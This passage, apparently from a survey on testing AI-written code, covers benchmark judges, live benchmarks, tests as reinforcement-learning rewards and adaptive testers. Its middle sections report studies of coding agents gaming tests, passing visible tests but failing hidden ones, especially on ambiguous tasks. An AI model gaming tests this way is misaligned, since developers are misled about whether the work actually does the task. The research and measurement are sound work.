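| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.1% | 58.6% | 75.4% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but their scores for the same games differed by up to 4.6 points, so scores from different judges shouldn't appear in the same ranking. A fixed judge can also play some games worse than others. When Huang and colleagues inspected 50 sessions, the agent had understood and played the game properly in 46. In one type of failure, it overlooked a small button and concluded that the game couldn't start.

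A benchmark can also replace its tasks regularly, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a benchmark that collects new tasks automatically, gives every model the same instructions and tools, and runs each model five times. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes another that adds new tasks continuously and supplies a ready-made environment for each. But scores from different months may come from different tasks, so a fair comparison requires running the older models again.

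### Tests as a training reward

Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earn a reward. For programming tasks, the reward often depends on how many tests a program passes. With a fixed suite, training therefore rewards any program that passes the tests, even if it doesn't do the task.

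*SpecBench* (2026) measured the difference between passing tests and doing the task. It gave coding agents a description of a program and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature, then ran hidden tests that combined those features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code.

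*SpecBench* treats the whole gap as a measure of gaming the tests, which probably overstates the problem. Combining features is harder than getting each one to work, so some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes. As *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to show that a model gamed the tests.

Models seem more likely to game tests when the task is unclear. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that gaming was far more common on ambiguous problems in every model tested, although only nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous. The study found no significant trend in gaming over time. Newer models might game tests less on tasks they can solve and more on harder ones.

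An adaptive tester, like the one Wang and colleagues trained against a coder in Code-A1, is harder to exploit than a fixed set of tests because its tests change as the coder improves. But if the tester writes a faulty test, training can teach the coder to satisfy it. One faulty duration test in Haeri and Ghelichi's study expected "1h 0m 0s" instead of "1h". A coder rewarded for passing that test would learn to add the unwanted zeros.

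The tester needs a carefully chosen reward too. If it earns a reward whenever its tests accept correct programs, it can write tests that accept everything. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward that avoids this. A test that accepts the correct programs earns more for each wrong program it rejects, and a test that rejects correct programs loses more for each wrong program it accepts. Both this system and Code-A1 still rely on fixed answers. This system uses trusted tests to decide which programs are correct, and Code-A1 uses reference solutions to check expected outputs.

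### Which checks to use first

It makes sense to start with parsing, type checking and other quick static checks. They usually take seconds and often show where the error is, and an adaptive tester can't learn much from a program that won't start. Play2Code, for example, builds each game, runs a quick automated test and fixes any errors before an agent plays it. In the robot domain, a parser would find the undeclared predicate in fault A. Formal proofs take more work, so they are better kept for programs where a mistake would have very serious consequences.

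Fixed tests should come next, for requirements that people can state in advance and for features that must keep working. For example, a test that delivers two boxes would reveal fault B, where dropping a box doesn't free the hand. Anthropic says the team behind its coding agent, Claude Code, first relied on feedback from employees and users, then added fixed evaluations. Without such evaluations, a team can't easily tell whether a change has made an agent worse or the results vary by chance. For a simple program with clear rules, static checks and fixed tests may be enough.

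Adaptive testing is most useful for programs that track a changing state, that a planner will search, or that people will use in ways the developers can't predict. For example, fault C lets the robot pick up a second box when its hand is full, and a tester that tries this would find the fault. On PlaytestArena, games written with Play2Code met 66.8% of the criteria on average across three models, compared with 52.2% for OpenGame, which doesn't play the games. Some of this gain came from Play2Code's memory of earlier games rather than from playtesting.

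A language model isn't always the best adaptive tester. In 12 hours of testing, the agent that Naziri and colleagues studied reached 73% to 85% as much code as the best specialised fuzzer on two compilers and the PostgreSQL database. On PyTorch, a machine-learning library, it reached 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the specialised tools. Naziri and colleagues suggest having fuzzers check properties that a language model finds in the documentation.

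When an adaptive test finds a real error, developers should add the failing input to the fixed suite. For fault C, that input is the sequence "pick, pick", and the second pick should fail. The suite can then check for the same error after every change, without another search.
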